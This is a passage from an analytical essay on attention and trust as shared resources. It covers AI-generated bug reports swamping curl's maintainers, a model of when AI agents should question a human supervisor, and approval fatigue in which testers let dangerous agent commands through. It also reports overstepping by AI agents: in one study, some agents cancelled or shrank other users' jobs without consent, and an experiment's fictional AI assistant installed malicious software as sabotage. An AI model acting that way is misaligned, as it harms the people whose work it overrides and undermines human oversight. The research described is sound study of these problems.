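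| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | Paid rewards for valid reports |
| February 2026 | Many, often invented by AI | Ended the rewards |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate, mostly accurate | Handled them as before, without rewards |
| July 2026 | Almost none | Refused all reports for the month |
| October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Moved less serious reports into public view |
| November 2026 | 45 in a single email | Spread them over several days |

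At first the problem was pollution by AI-written reports of functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. The team had to investigate each report to find out that it was invented. It stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026, partly to discourage such reports. By April the invented reports had almost disappeared, as Stenberg describes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and 15% to 16% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of rewards does, because the number of reports rose rather than fell.

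The team remained under strain even as reports improved. Stenberg notes in slides that a good report takes longer to assess than a bad one. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, and Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes Stenberg as saying that the workload had begun to worry Stenberg's family. Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026), reported about ten a day over a weekend and the days that followed. If each took two person-hours, a team of seven would each spend nearly three hours a day on reports, including weekends.

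*ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) explains why the curl team can't follow the advice Stenberg often gets to ignore anything written with AI. Every one of the hundreds of reports the team had received in recent months involved AI, and many described real flaws that could harm users. The team can't quietly drop the minor ones either, because if it declines to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue (as an entry called a CVE), the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. In principle, curl can exclude people from its reviewers' time, but doing so may leave its users less safe.

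On 26 October, curl started handling all but the most serious reports in public. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. He hopes more people will share the work.

Code changes written with AI also increased steeply. Some contributors pasted in long AI explanations, and Stenberg suspected that they didn't understand their own changes. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. Unlike a monthly quota, this ties the rate of submission to the rate of review, because a contributor can send a third proposal only after someone has dealt with one of the first two. But the limit is per person, and the number of contributors has grown. By *Daniel's week* (5 December 2026), curl was on course to merge code from more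 authors, and many more first-time authors, than in any previous year.

### A long queue or a shrinking pool of reviewers

A backlog is a sign of congestion and doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are becoming less willing to review. Suppose a team can judge 10 reports a week and receives 15 a week for eight weeks. It ends up with 40 waiting. If arrivals then fall to 5 a week, the team clears the backlog in another eight weeks.

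Now suppose that the people who did 40% of the judging quit when the rush ends. The remaining team can manage only 6 reports a week. If 5 arrive each week, the backlog shrinks by one a week and takes 40 weeks to clear. If 7 arrive, the team never catches up. The queue is equally long in both cases on the day the rush ends, so we can't tell from its length whether the pool of reviewers is depleted. As with other resources, we have to see what happens once the load drops.

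Curl's month off is the closest thing to a test. The maintainers felt relief within a few days and had "healed and re-energized" by the end, Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). They worked on neglected features and travelled. Ordinary bug reports and code proposals piled up during the slower month, but the team soon brought them back to normal levels.

This looks like congestion plus tiredness that a few weeks can cure. Recovery seems to have been faster than the half-life of roughly three months implied by the census and Pandora data, though a maintainer's description of a holiday is much weaker evidence than an experiment. The month also provides no evidence about people who had already left. The break did not reduce demand for long. Stenberg's other security teams, which had taken no break, saw little slowdown in July, and by October curl's key maintainers were again close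 to their limit. Stenberg wrote then that they lacked the time, the people "or even will" to handle an endless stream of reports at that pace.

That remark is about willingness as well as time, so it fits depletion better than congestion. In these accounts, though, the maintainers are exhausted and still working. It would be evidence of actual depletion if resignations rose more among the most heavily loaded reviewers than among similar reviewers with less work. Neither arXiv nor curl appears to have published such figures.

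Reviewers can also stop reading work by strangers while still reading work by people they know. There is some evidence of this at arXiv, where, Gault reports, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author since January 2026. Before that, an academic email address was enough. The rule probably keeps out a lot of junk, but it also makes entry harder for honest newcomers who don't know anyone to ask. arXiv as an institution made the rule to protect its moderators, so it doesn't prove that individual moderators have stopped wanting to read unknown authors.

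The curl project instead opened more of its work to strangers. Stenberg thinks AI gives many of the new contributors the help and confidence they need. Some of them may eventually become reviewers, and AI would then have helped to replace the reviewing time it uses up. For now, the newcomers give Stenberg more work to review.

Companies that depend on curl have done little to add to the supply of reviewers' time. During the July break, curl kept serving customers who paid for support. This gave other companies a reason to sign up if they were worried, but none did. They may have judged the risk to be small, and curl needed no emergency entries in the CVE catalogue that month. But they also benefit from the volunteers' work whether or not they pay.

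### Can AI also do the reviewing?

AI can take over part of the judging. The curl team uses AI tools to check proposed code changes, although people still approve each one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that nobody can now look through all of each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the most valuable.

Two sets of reports to curl show how accurate such tools have become, and where they still fall short. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security flaws, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers' verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026):

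| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The service was right that something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but right about the kind of problem in only 11%. Part of that gap arose because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. In the one case that was completely wrong, the suggested fix would have created the flaw the service had reported. Nearly two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. In early December the service sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after its next release.

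The best result comes from a company that has people check the AI's work before submitting it. AISLE (2026) says that curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings (97%) that the company submitted in August. The figure is from AISLE's own press release, but the release also quotes Stenberg praising the company's accuracy and its "team of skilled humans", and he had asked it for a full security review. People still did some of the judging, but AISLE paid for it.

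These results suggest that AI can remove most of the work of weeding out false reports, but it helps less with deciding which real problems matter. Many of the flaws that AI finds in curl depend on strange combinations of settings that no user is likely to try, so someone who knows how people use the program has to judge whether a fix is worth the trouble. Mathematics has a similar problem even when a proof is correct. Buzzard complains that AI-written papers often explain their results badly, and a reader who wants to understand one still has to take the time to do so.

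AI review also has to keep up with AI writing. If AI does a share s of the work on each report, the same people can handle 1/(1 − s) times as many reports in the same hours. Reports to curl roughly doubled between 2025 and the spring of 2026, and absorbing a doubling would require AI to do half the work. At ten reports a day, about twenty times the 2025 rate, AI would have to do 95%.

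## One person supervising many AI agents

Someone who runs several AI agents chose to start each of them, unlike a volunteer reviewer, who has little say over who sends in work. The agents still compete for that person's time. One may need to know which currency to use in a report, another may need permission to delete some files, and a third may have finished a task and need the result checked.

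In mid-2026, running many agents at once was still unusual outside AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) counted how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, during one week in June. About two thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI's own users, only 11% kept to one at a time, and 29% at some point ran five or more at once.

At Anthropic, agents now work six hours for every hour an employee works, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. It quotes an engineer who faces "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* adds that in interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person. People are the bottleneck, but they aren't necessarily overloaded, since almost nothing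 may be lost when an agent waits through someone's lunch break.

### What one question costs the other agents

Suppose five agents are waiting for the same person. Answering one agent's question takes the person 1 minute and saves that agent 3 minutes of work, so its task gains 2 minutes. But the other four agents each wait an extra minute, losing 4 minutes in total. Together, the five tasks take 2 minutes longer than if the agent had worked out the answer itself.

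The loss is that large only while four other agents are waiting. If five questions arrive together and no more follow, the first answer delays four agents, the second delays three, and the last delays none. The table gives the totals, in minutes, when some agents ask and the rest work out their own answers.

| Agents that ask | Work saved | Time spent waiting | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
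| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Two or three questions give the best result. But if each agent considers only its own task, and the person answers in random order, a fourth agent will ask too, because it expects to wait 2.5 minutes and save 3. A fifth expects to wait exactly as long as it saves. With five questions, the whole benefit is gone, as in an open-access fishery.

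### A model of when agents should ask

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled a more realistic version of this problem. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It also has some work that doesn't depend on the missing information. Each period runs as follows:

1. A central controller decides whether to send the person a new question. A question then stays open until the person answers it or the agent withdraws it.
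2. The person is available with probability a and, if available, answers at most one question.
3. Each agent searches existing records for the information, does a unit of its other work, or waits.
4. An answer or a successful search supplies the missing information. A task ends once its agent has the information and has done the other work.

The controller's objective is to minimise the total penalty. Each unfinished task adds w per period, each search adds c, each question adds κ for the interruption, and each answer adds η for the person's time.

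The records contain the information with probability p, and if they do, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of finding the answer is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second if the first fails, and 14% on the third if both fail. Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records, which strengthens the case for asking.

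An agent can also keep searching after it has asked. If it has no other work left and the person is away, another search is worthwhile when

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

because success saves the person an answer and saves the task an average wait of 1/a periods.

This condition leaves out the other agents. To include them, Wang and colleagues calculate a "pairwise price of shared attention" for every two tasks. This is the lowest expected cost when both tasks share one person, minus the lowest expected cost when each has its own person. In the simplest case, where only the person can supply the information and no other work remains, the price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by a. Suppose the person is available half the time (a = 0.5) and the tasks cost 4 and 1 per period to delay. The person should answer the task with the higher delay cost first. The other task then waits two extra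 periods on average, at a cost of 1 per period, so the price is 2.

The controller adds these prices to each task's standalone cost and picks the actions with the lowest estimated total. This can make a search worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a search costs 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time, the person is available a quarter of the time, an answer from them costs 0.5, and each task costs 1 per period of delay. For a single agent with no other work, searching saves an average of 0.24 × (0.5 + 4) = 1.08, which is less than the search costs, so the agent should wait. If a second agent is also waiting and can't find its own answer, a successful search by the first also spares the second four periods of delay. The average saving rises to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, so the first agent should search.

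### How much does the price help?

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough for them to calculate the lowest possible cost exactly.

| Rule | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Price on shared attention | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Same calculation without the price | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% |
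| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |

The calculation does nearly as well on average without the price, so most of its improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing the costs of searching and asking at all. Including the price helps more as the number of agents grows, reducing costs by an average of 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

The researchers had AI agents carry out groups of four purchases while a scripted human answered their questions. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the price cut the average number of questions from 4.0 to 3.0 and reduced costs by 11.2%. The model had predicted a similar saving of 9.4%, but there were only ten groups and the saving varied widely. When the human was always available and searching was still expensive, the price made no difference. The price can do slight harm if the controller badly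 underestimates how often the human is available.

### When asking more often is better

In the model, a well-designed agent does not always ask as few questions as possible. Suppose the records contain the answer half the time, one search is enough to tell whether they do, and the person is available half the time. A search carries a penalty of 0.1, and each of the other penalties is 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person answers half the time.

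An agent with one unit of other work left should ask immediately. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent works, whereas searching first would have delayed that work. If the person is away, the agent searches and withdraws its question if the search succeeds. The person now answers 75% of the time. In this example, letting agents withdraw questions also increases the number of answers but reduces the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. More requests alone are therefore not evidence of overuse.

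An agent also can't judge how urgent its question is from its own task alone. For example, one agent may have an urgent task whose answer is probably in the records, while another has a less urgent task whose answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first. But if a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, it may be better to answer the less urgent question first and let the urgent task's agent search the records, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task.

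This model assumes that the person never gets tired, always answers correctly, and is as likely to be available after a hundred questions as after one. It therefore describes congestion, and we need other evidence to know whether frequent questions make people worse at answering them.

### Do people stop reading approval requests?

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, so a user may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, testers got one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

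Anthropic published these results to support replacing most manual approvals with that check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Part of the later decline may reflect differences between testers, since people who click without reading may get through more requests before the dangerous one appears.

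In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. In the same company's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they still seem willing to object when a decision requires thought.

Some people avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied, including 80 that involved automatic approval. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Sending fewer requests later won't bring these users back, just as sending fewer notifications doesn't bring back people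 who have turned them off.

### Tiredness, habituation and loss of skill

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish testers who were tired from those who had learned that requests were nearly always harmless. Tiredness should mostly pass after a night's sleep, but habituation, the learned tendency to ignore something familiar, should last longer if the next morning's requests look the same.

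A researcher could test this by showing everyone 50 harmless requests, then the dangerous one either immediately or the next day. If people again caught it about 17% of the time after sleeping, tiredness would be the likely cause of the drop. If they still caught it only 5% of the time, habituation would seem more likely.

Habituation resembles the blindness to poor advertisements that Google measured, so improving the requests should help more than giving the supervisor rest. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. A person who reads every request would spend nearly three hours for each dangerous one. If software approves 90% of the harmless requests and passes on all the dangerous ones, the time falls to about 17 minutes.

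A supervisor who has lost the relevant skill may read everything attentively and still miss the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on a paradox Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and her colleagues also warn that companies may train later models on feedback from people who have stopped checking properly.

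The evidence that people are already losing skills by relying on AI agents is weaker than the evidence for careless approval. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own reports. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study of 132 Anthropic engineers, many of whom worried about losing deeper coding skills. Their worry is plausible, but the study didn't measure skill loss.

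Engineers lose practice at coding because an agent does the coding, so "oversight degrades the overseer" is also slightly wrong about the cause. They would lose practice at least as fast if they never checked the agent's work, and careful checking might even preserve some of the skill.

A remedy for fatigue can make the loss of skill worse. Software that handles routine approvals gives people a rest and makes the remaining requests more worth reading, but it also gives people less practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend protecting attention by rotating supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue, along with separate measures to preserve expertise. Rotation preserves coding skill only if people spend some of their time away from supervision writing code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that oversight can deteriorate long before any particular failure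 gets through, so an organisation may have to test its supervisors to detect the decline.

### Agents that work for different people

Someone who runs five agents can pause one of them or let software decide which requests get through. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which an agent sends its request to an orchestrator, a program that decides whether to involve a person. The person's attention is therefore excludable, and if all five agents work for that person, the delays they cause one another hold up the person's own tasks. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats supervision as a problem of allocating scarce attention, which fits this case better than a commons does. The person can still allocate it badly, for instance by continuing to approve commands after they stop reading them.

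The problem is closer to a commons when the agents serve different people. Suppose five colleagues each have an agent that needs answers from the same security expert. As in the earlier example, each colleague gains 2 minutes by having a question answered, while the other four lose 4 minutes between them. The expert could refuse, but an employer may require them to answer everyone. Trivial requests from one team might also get the expert into the habit of approving, so that they approve a dangerous request from another team. None of these studies measured that effect.

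*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code, rather than a person's attention. Teams did worse in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent.

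Greed explains only part of the gap. Some GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, several times per trial, but many agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In Hardin's commons, by contrast, every herdsman uses the pasture. The larger problem seems to have been that nobody took responsibility for setting priorities. When the researchers added a lead agent to the Claude teams and told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent, even though every user still had a separate agent.

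## Trust shared by sellers, news sources and AI systems

Someone who buys a bag of apples or reads a story on social media often can't tell who produced it, so they judge it by what similar apples or stories have been like. Economists use the term "collective reputation" for the reputation a group shares when outsiders can't tell its members apart. When one member lets a customer down, trust in all of them falls.

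Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, argued that this happens only when outsiders know something about individual members but not everything. If customers knew each member's full record, they would ignore the group's. If they knew nothing about individuals, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name. The second claim holds for large groups, but a member of a very small group still has some reason to behave well, because its own conduct makes up much of the group's average.

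### Reputation as a stock

Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, treat a shared reputation as a common property resource and apply the mathematics of fisheries to it. Their example is Washington State's apples. Shoppers can't taste an apple before they buy it, so they rely on how good Washington apples have been before. Call the reputation R. It changes at the rate

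s × (average quality − R)

where s is the speed at which buyers learn. If s is 0.5 per year, half of any gap between reputation and actual quality closes in about 1.4 years. In the meantime, a grower can sell poor apples at the price that earlier, better apples earned. Winfree and McCluskey call this "extracting" reputation from the stock.

Suppose each firm sells one crate a year, buyers pay $1 for each point of reputation, and a crate of quality q costs q²/200 dollars to produce. A firm that lowers its quality from 90 to 80 saves $8.50 a year. Once buyers notice, the lower reputation costs the group $10 a year, split equally among its members.

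A firm with no partners would bear the whole $10 loss, so it would keep its quality up. With two members, the firm that cuts quality loses only $5 and comes out $3.50 ahead, while its partner loses $5. With twenty, the firm loses 50 cents and comes out $8 ahead, while the other nineteen lose $9.50 between them.

The others have the same incentive, so quality falls until no firm wants to cut it further. In Winfree and McCluskey's model, with N firms, this happens when

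p′(R) = (1 + iN/s) × c′(q)

where p′ is what one more point of reputation adds to the price, c′ is what one more point of quality costs, and i is the discount rate. Adding members raises the right-hand side, so firms settle at a lower quality. Faster learning by buyers has the opposite effect.

The formula assumes that firms expect their rivals to match any change in reputation point for point. This discourages cheating, because a firm that lowers the group's reputation expects the others to lower it further. Winfree and McCluskey infer the matching from the fact that quality equals reputation in the long run. But the two are equal only at the resting point, so a firm can't infer from this how its rivals would react if reputation moved away from that point. If rivals don't react, the condition becomes p′(R) = N(1 + i/s) × c′(q), and sharing a reputation does much more damage. The table uses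 the costs and prices above, with a discount rate of 5%.

| Members | Quality if rivals match | Profit per firm | Quality if rivals don't react | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | $50 | 91 | $50 |
| 2 | 83 | $49 | 45 | $35 |
| 20 | 33 | $28 | 5 | $4 |

In both versions, quality declines as the group grows. Two firms can share a name at almost no cost in one version, but lose nearly a third of their profit in the other. Real firms probably fall between the two.

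A shared reputation is only partly like a fishery, because honest use doesn't deplete it. A grower can sell a thousand good crates under the Washington name without weakening it, and writers such as Albert Hirschman and Diego Gambetta have argued that trust grows with use. Only poor quality damages the reputation, so this is another case of pollution, like the poor advertisements on Google.

Washington's growers behaved roughly as the model predicts. Their grading system rewarded colour, shape and size, but not taste. An earlier study by Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro, using prices from 1996 to 1999, found that the state's apples had a good but declining reputation. Growers as a group wanted old apples off the market, and the industry persuaded the legislature to largely ban the sale of last year's crop as fresh fruit after 1 October. But one packing house, Evans Fruit, wanted to sell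 its old apples at the fresh price. It sued to overturn the law, and a judge ruled in its favour in September 2002.

### Why a bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it

In the apple model, reputation recovers as soon as quality improves. Tirole describes a group whose members never find it worthwhile to improve.

In a hypothetical trade, 30% of members are always honest, 10% always cheat and 60% do whatever pays better. Trusted work pays $10 more per period than other work, and cheating earns an extra $2 in either kind. If a member has ever cheated, customers have a 50% chance of finding out. They offer trusted work to someone with no known offences only if they think that person is at least 85% likely to be honest. Each period, newcomers replace 10% of members.

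Honesty and cheating by the 60% can each sustain themselves. If the 60% behave honestly, about 94% of the members who look clean are honest, and customers trust them. Cheating would then bring in $2 a period but carry a 50% chance of losing $10, so honesty is more profitable. If the 60% cheat, only 44% of the members who look clean are honest. Customers then trust nobody, so honesty earns nothing and the 60% have no reason to stop cheating.

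Suppose the trade starts out honest, but for one period cheating becomes so profitable that all of the 60% do it. They keep cheating afterwards because their records are spoiled. Even if all later newcomers behaved honestly, apart from the 10% who always cheat, customers would remain suspicious for another 12 periods, until enough of the old cheaters had left.

A newcomer who stays honest for those 12 periods gives up cheating income worth about $11.70 today, if people discount the future by 5% per period and allow for the chance of leaving. The later benefit of a clean record is worth at most $5.30. So the newcomer cheats too, and the next newcomers face the same choice. After 44 periods, 99% of the original members have left, but the distrust remains and is still justified.

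A crackdown that stops all cheating for one period changes little. Afterwards, a newcomer who stays honest gives up about $11.30 for a reward of at most $6.20. Unlike a fishery, which recovers when the boats stay in port for a while, this trade recovers only if honesty lasts long enough for customers to notice. Tirole presents the result as an example, not a general law. It depends on customers being unable to tell who is new, because newcomers who could prove they had joined after the scandal wouldn't inherit the suspicion.

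### Buyers who leave a marketplace after one bad seller

Online marketplaces publish a record for each seller, which should limit this problem. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested how well these records work on eBay. They argued that buyers draw conclusions about the whole platform from a single purchase, so a buyer who has a bad experience with one seller may stop using eBay, and the other sellers lose a potential customer.

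The published ratings gave buyers little warning, since more than 99% of the average seller's ratings were positive. Many disappointed buyers leave no rating, so Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's positive ratings by all of that seller's transactions, rated or not. This measure, which buyers couldn't see, averaged only about two thirds and varied much more between sellers.

People who buy from bad sellers may differ from other buyers in ways that also make them more likely to leave. An experiment dealt with this by changing eBay's search results for randomly chosen buyers, so that sellers who did well on the hidden measure appeared higher. Those buyers were more likely to buy again.

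This is good evidence that one seller's quality affects the others' sales, and it measures what people did rather than what they said. It also shows why trust in a marketplace is easier to protect than trust in a state's apples. eBay loses money whenever any seller drives a buyer away, so it has a sole owner's reason to act. Unlike an individual honest seller, it can also decide which sellers buyers see first.

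### Do people blame all AI systems for what one does?

No single company owns the reputation of AI. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether people hold one system's behaviour against other systems. Participants read about an assistant at work, described as either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its coworkers got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

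| Group that participants rated | After normal behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, with 720 people, blame spread to human assistants as well as to chatbots, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs or humans in general. When the AI committed sabotage, their rating of all AIs rose by 1.10 points, about 40% of the increase for Ezal itself. Sabotage by the human did not significantly change their view of humans in general.

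"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this result. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. They also knew thousands of humans and had much less experience with AI, so it was reasonable for one new example to change their view of AI more. Only 21% of those in the second experiment used AI or robotic devices at work. People who now use two or three assistants every day may be better at telling them apart, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with them.

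The ratings also measure moral judgement immediately after a fictional story, which differs from trust. Other research comes closer to measuring trust. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others in which an AI's mistake about welfare payments affected people's view of similar AIs more than an official's mistake affected their view of other officials. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an earlier "one bad apple" study, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

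Blame doesn't always spread across a team, though. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, they trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI and in the team did not fall significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect. An obvious culprit, like the technician here, may keep blame from spreading.

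If blame does spread between AI systems, a company that releases an unreliable assistant keeps the revenue while its competitors share the loss of trust. None of these experiments followed people over time, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

### A newspaper that gained readers by lowering trust

Lower trust in a group doesn't have to hurt every member. If people can identify a reliable source, they may turn to it because they trust the others less. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper.

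In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited readers to take a short picture quiz, and 17,199 did. A randomly chosen half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to identify the AI-generated ones. The other half, the control group, saw only real pictures and guessed which countries they came from. People got 28% of the questions right in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the control group.

People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news sources fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though the fall was 0.1 in an earlier version of the study, from 2025. Their trust in the *Süddeutsche* also fell slightly, by about 0.02 points, compared with the control group's rating of 2.91 out of 3.

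Yet they visited its website more. Daily visits rose by 2.5% over the next three days, then the effect faded and was indistinguishable from zero by the third week. Subscribers in the AI quiz group were also less likely to cancel. After five months, their retention rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher, which meant roughly a third fewer cancellations. The researchers could track about 6,000 people, so the difference was around 35 cancellations.

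Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which readers want accurate news and every source makes some errors. Suppose the newspaper's error is 1 and a typical website's is 4. AI fakes add 4 to the website's error but only 1 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper checks its pictures. The newspaper's error has doubled, so readers are right to trust it less. But the gap between its error and the website's has grown from 3 to 6, which gives them more reason to read it. If the newspaper couldn't filter out any fakes, its error would rise to 5 and the gap would stay at 3. Readers would then be paying for less accurate news with no greater advantage over the free website, and some would stop buying it.

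Demand can therefore rise as trust falls. When a fishery's stock falls, every boat catches less for the same effort, but a source that people can identify as trustworthy may do better when general trust falls. That gives it less reason to protect the common stock of trust, and the newspaper may even have an incentive to reduce it. The researchers estimate that the extra subscribers were worth €456,000 a year, but the quiz also reduced trust in Germany's public broadcasters, which got nothing in return.

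The experiment doesn't show that the newspaper took readers from anyone else, because it recorded visits only to the newspaper's own site. The participants were also unusual in that about 94% were subscribers, who already trusted the paper almost as much as the scale allowed. The increase in visits came from heavy readers, while light readers didn't change their habits. A less trusted newspaper might lose more from the same warning than it gains.

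A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect of the quiz on concern or trust. The team also ran a larger trial in autumn 2025, with deepfake videos and about 150,000 subscribers. Its registry entry, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), lists no results yet. The trial includes a group that received no email, so it should separate the effect of the warning from the effect of hearing from the newspaper.

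People can also shift their reliance from other people to machines. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) found that people were more likely to choose AI guidance when they trusted the available human informants less. That shift would help AI companies even if their products hadn't improved. A survey that asked only about trust in human experts would record a loss, though people's total reliance on humans and AI may not have fallen.

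### Brands, certificates and provenance

The newspaper could gain because readers knew its name. A brand lets a seller keep more of the benefit of its good work and makes it bear more of the harm from its failures. In terms of the four tests, a brand makes trust excludable. Some of Washington's large packing houses, such as Stemilt Growers, put their own stickers on their apples for this reason. Smaller growers who sell under the state's name alone still have an incentive to cut quality.

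A name alone doesn't stop people from holding one AI's behavior against others. Participants knew Ezal by name and still held its sabotage against other AIs. They had never heard of Ezal or any of its rivals, so they had no separate record to judge each one by. People who answer university surveys more readily than government ones seem to rely on such records.

Even a well-known brand may not fully separate an AI product's reputation from those of other products, because many products run on the same model. A serious mistake in one is then evidence about the others that share its model, so customers who stop trusting all of them would be reasoning correctly.

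Certification instead keeps the shared name and controls who may use it. To use the Galician veal label, producers must be in that region of north-west Spain and meet strict standards. According to Winfree and McCluskey, Spanish consumers will pay a significant premium for the labelled veal. In the apple example, requiring all twenty firms to produce a quality of 91 would raise each firm's profit from $28 to $50, even in the version where rivals match each other.

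A group could instead threaten to punish cheats by letting everyone's quality fall for a while. But this hurts honest members too, and the damage to reputation continues after the punishment ends. Winfree and McCluskey doubt that such a threat would work among as many producers as Washington has.

Provenance is a record of where something came from. For a photograph, this might be a digital signature that shows which camera took it and who has edited it since. Such a signature would let a newspaper prove that a picture is its own, but not that the caption is true. Similarly, the "Washington Apple" sticker guarantees where an apple was grown, but not how it tastes. So provenance helps most when people already know whether the source is any good.

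These devices all tend to favour established names. A small, honest producer may sell too little for customers to learn anything about it, and would be better off sharing a reputation. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) shows that membership of a shared brand can motivate such firms to invest in quality, because customers learn more about the group than they would about each firm. The brand also encourages free riding, so whether quality rises depends on which effect is stronger. If the best producers leave to build their own brands, the average quality of those still using the shared name will fall.

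### When a fall in trust is an improvement

Fishery managers generally want more fish, but more trust isn't clearly better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. Lee and See reached a similar conclusion about automation, as *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) explains. They argued that trust should match a system's actual reliability, because too much or too little leads to worse results.

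Suppose it costs $2 to check an AI assistant's answer, and an error that nobody catches costs $20. Checking is worthwhile if the assistant is wrong more than 10% of the time. One assistant is wrong 20% of the time, so unchecked errors cost its users an average of $4 per answer. When they lose trust and start checking, they save $2 per answer. Another assistant is wrong only 2% of the time, so unchecked errors cost its users an average of 40 cents per answer. If they start checking because of a scandal at the company behind the first assistant, they lose $1.60 per answer.

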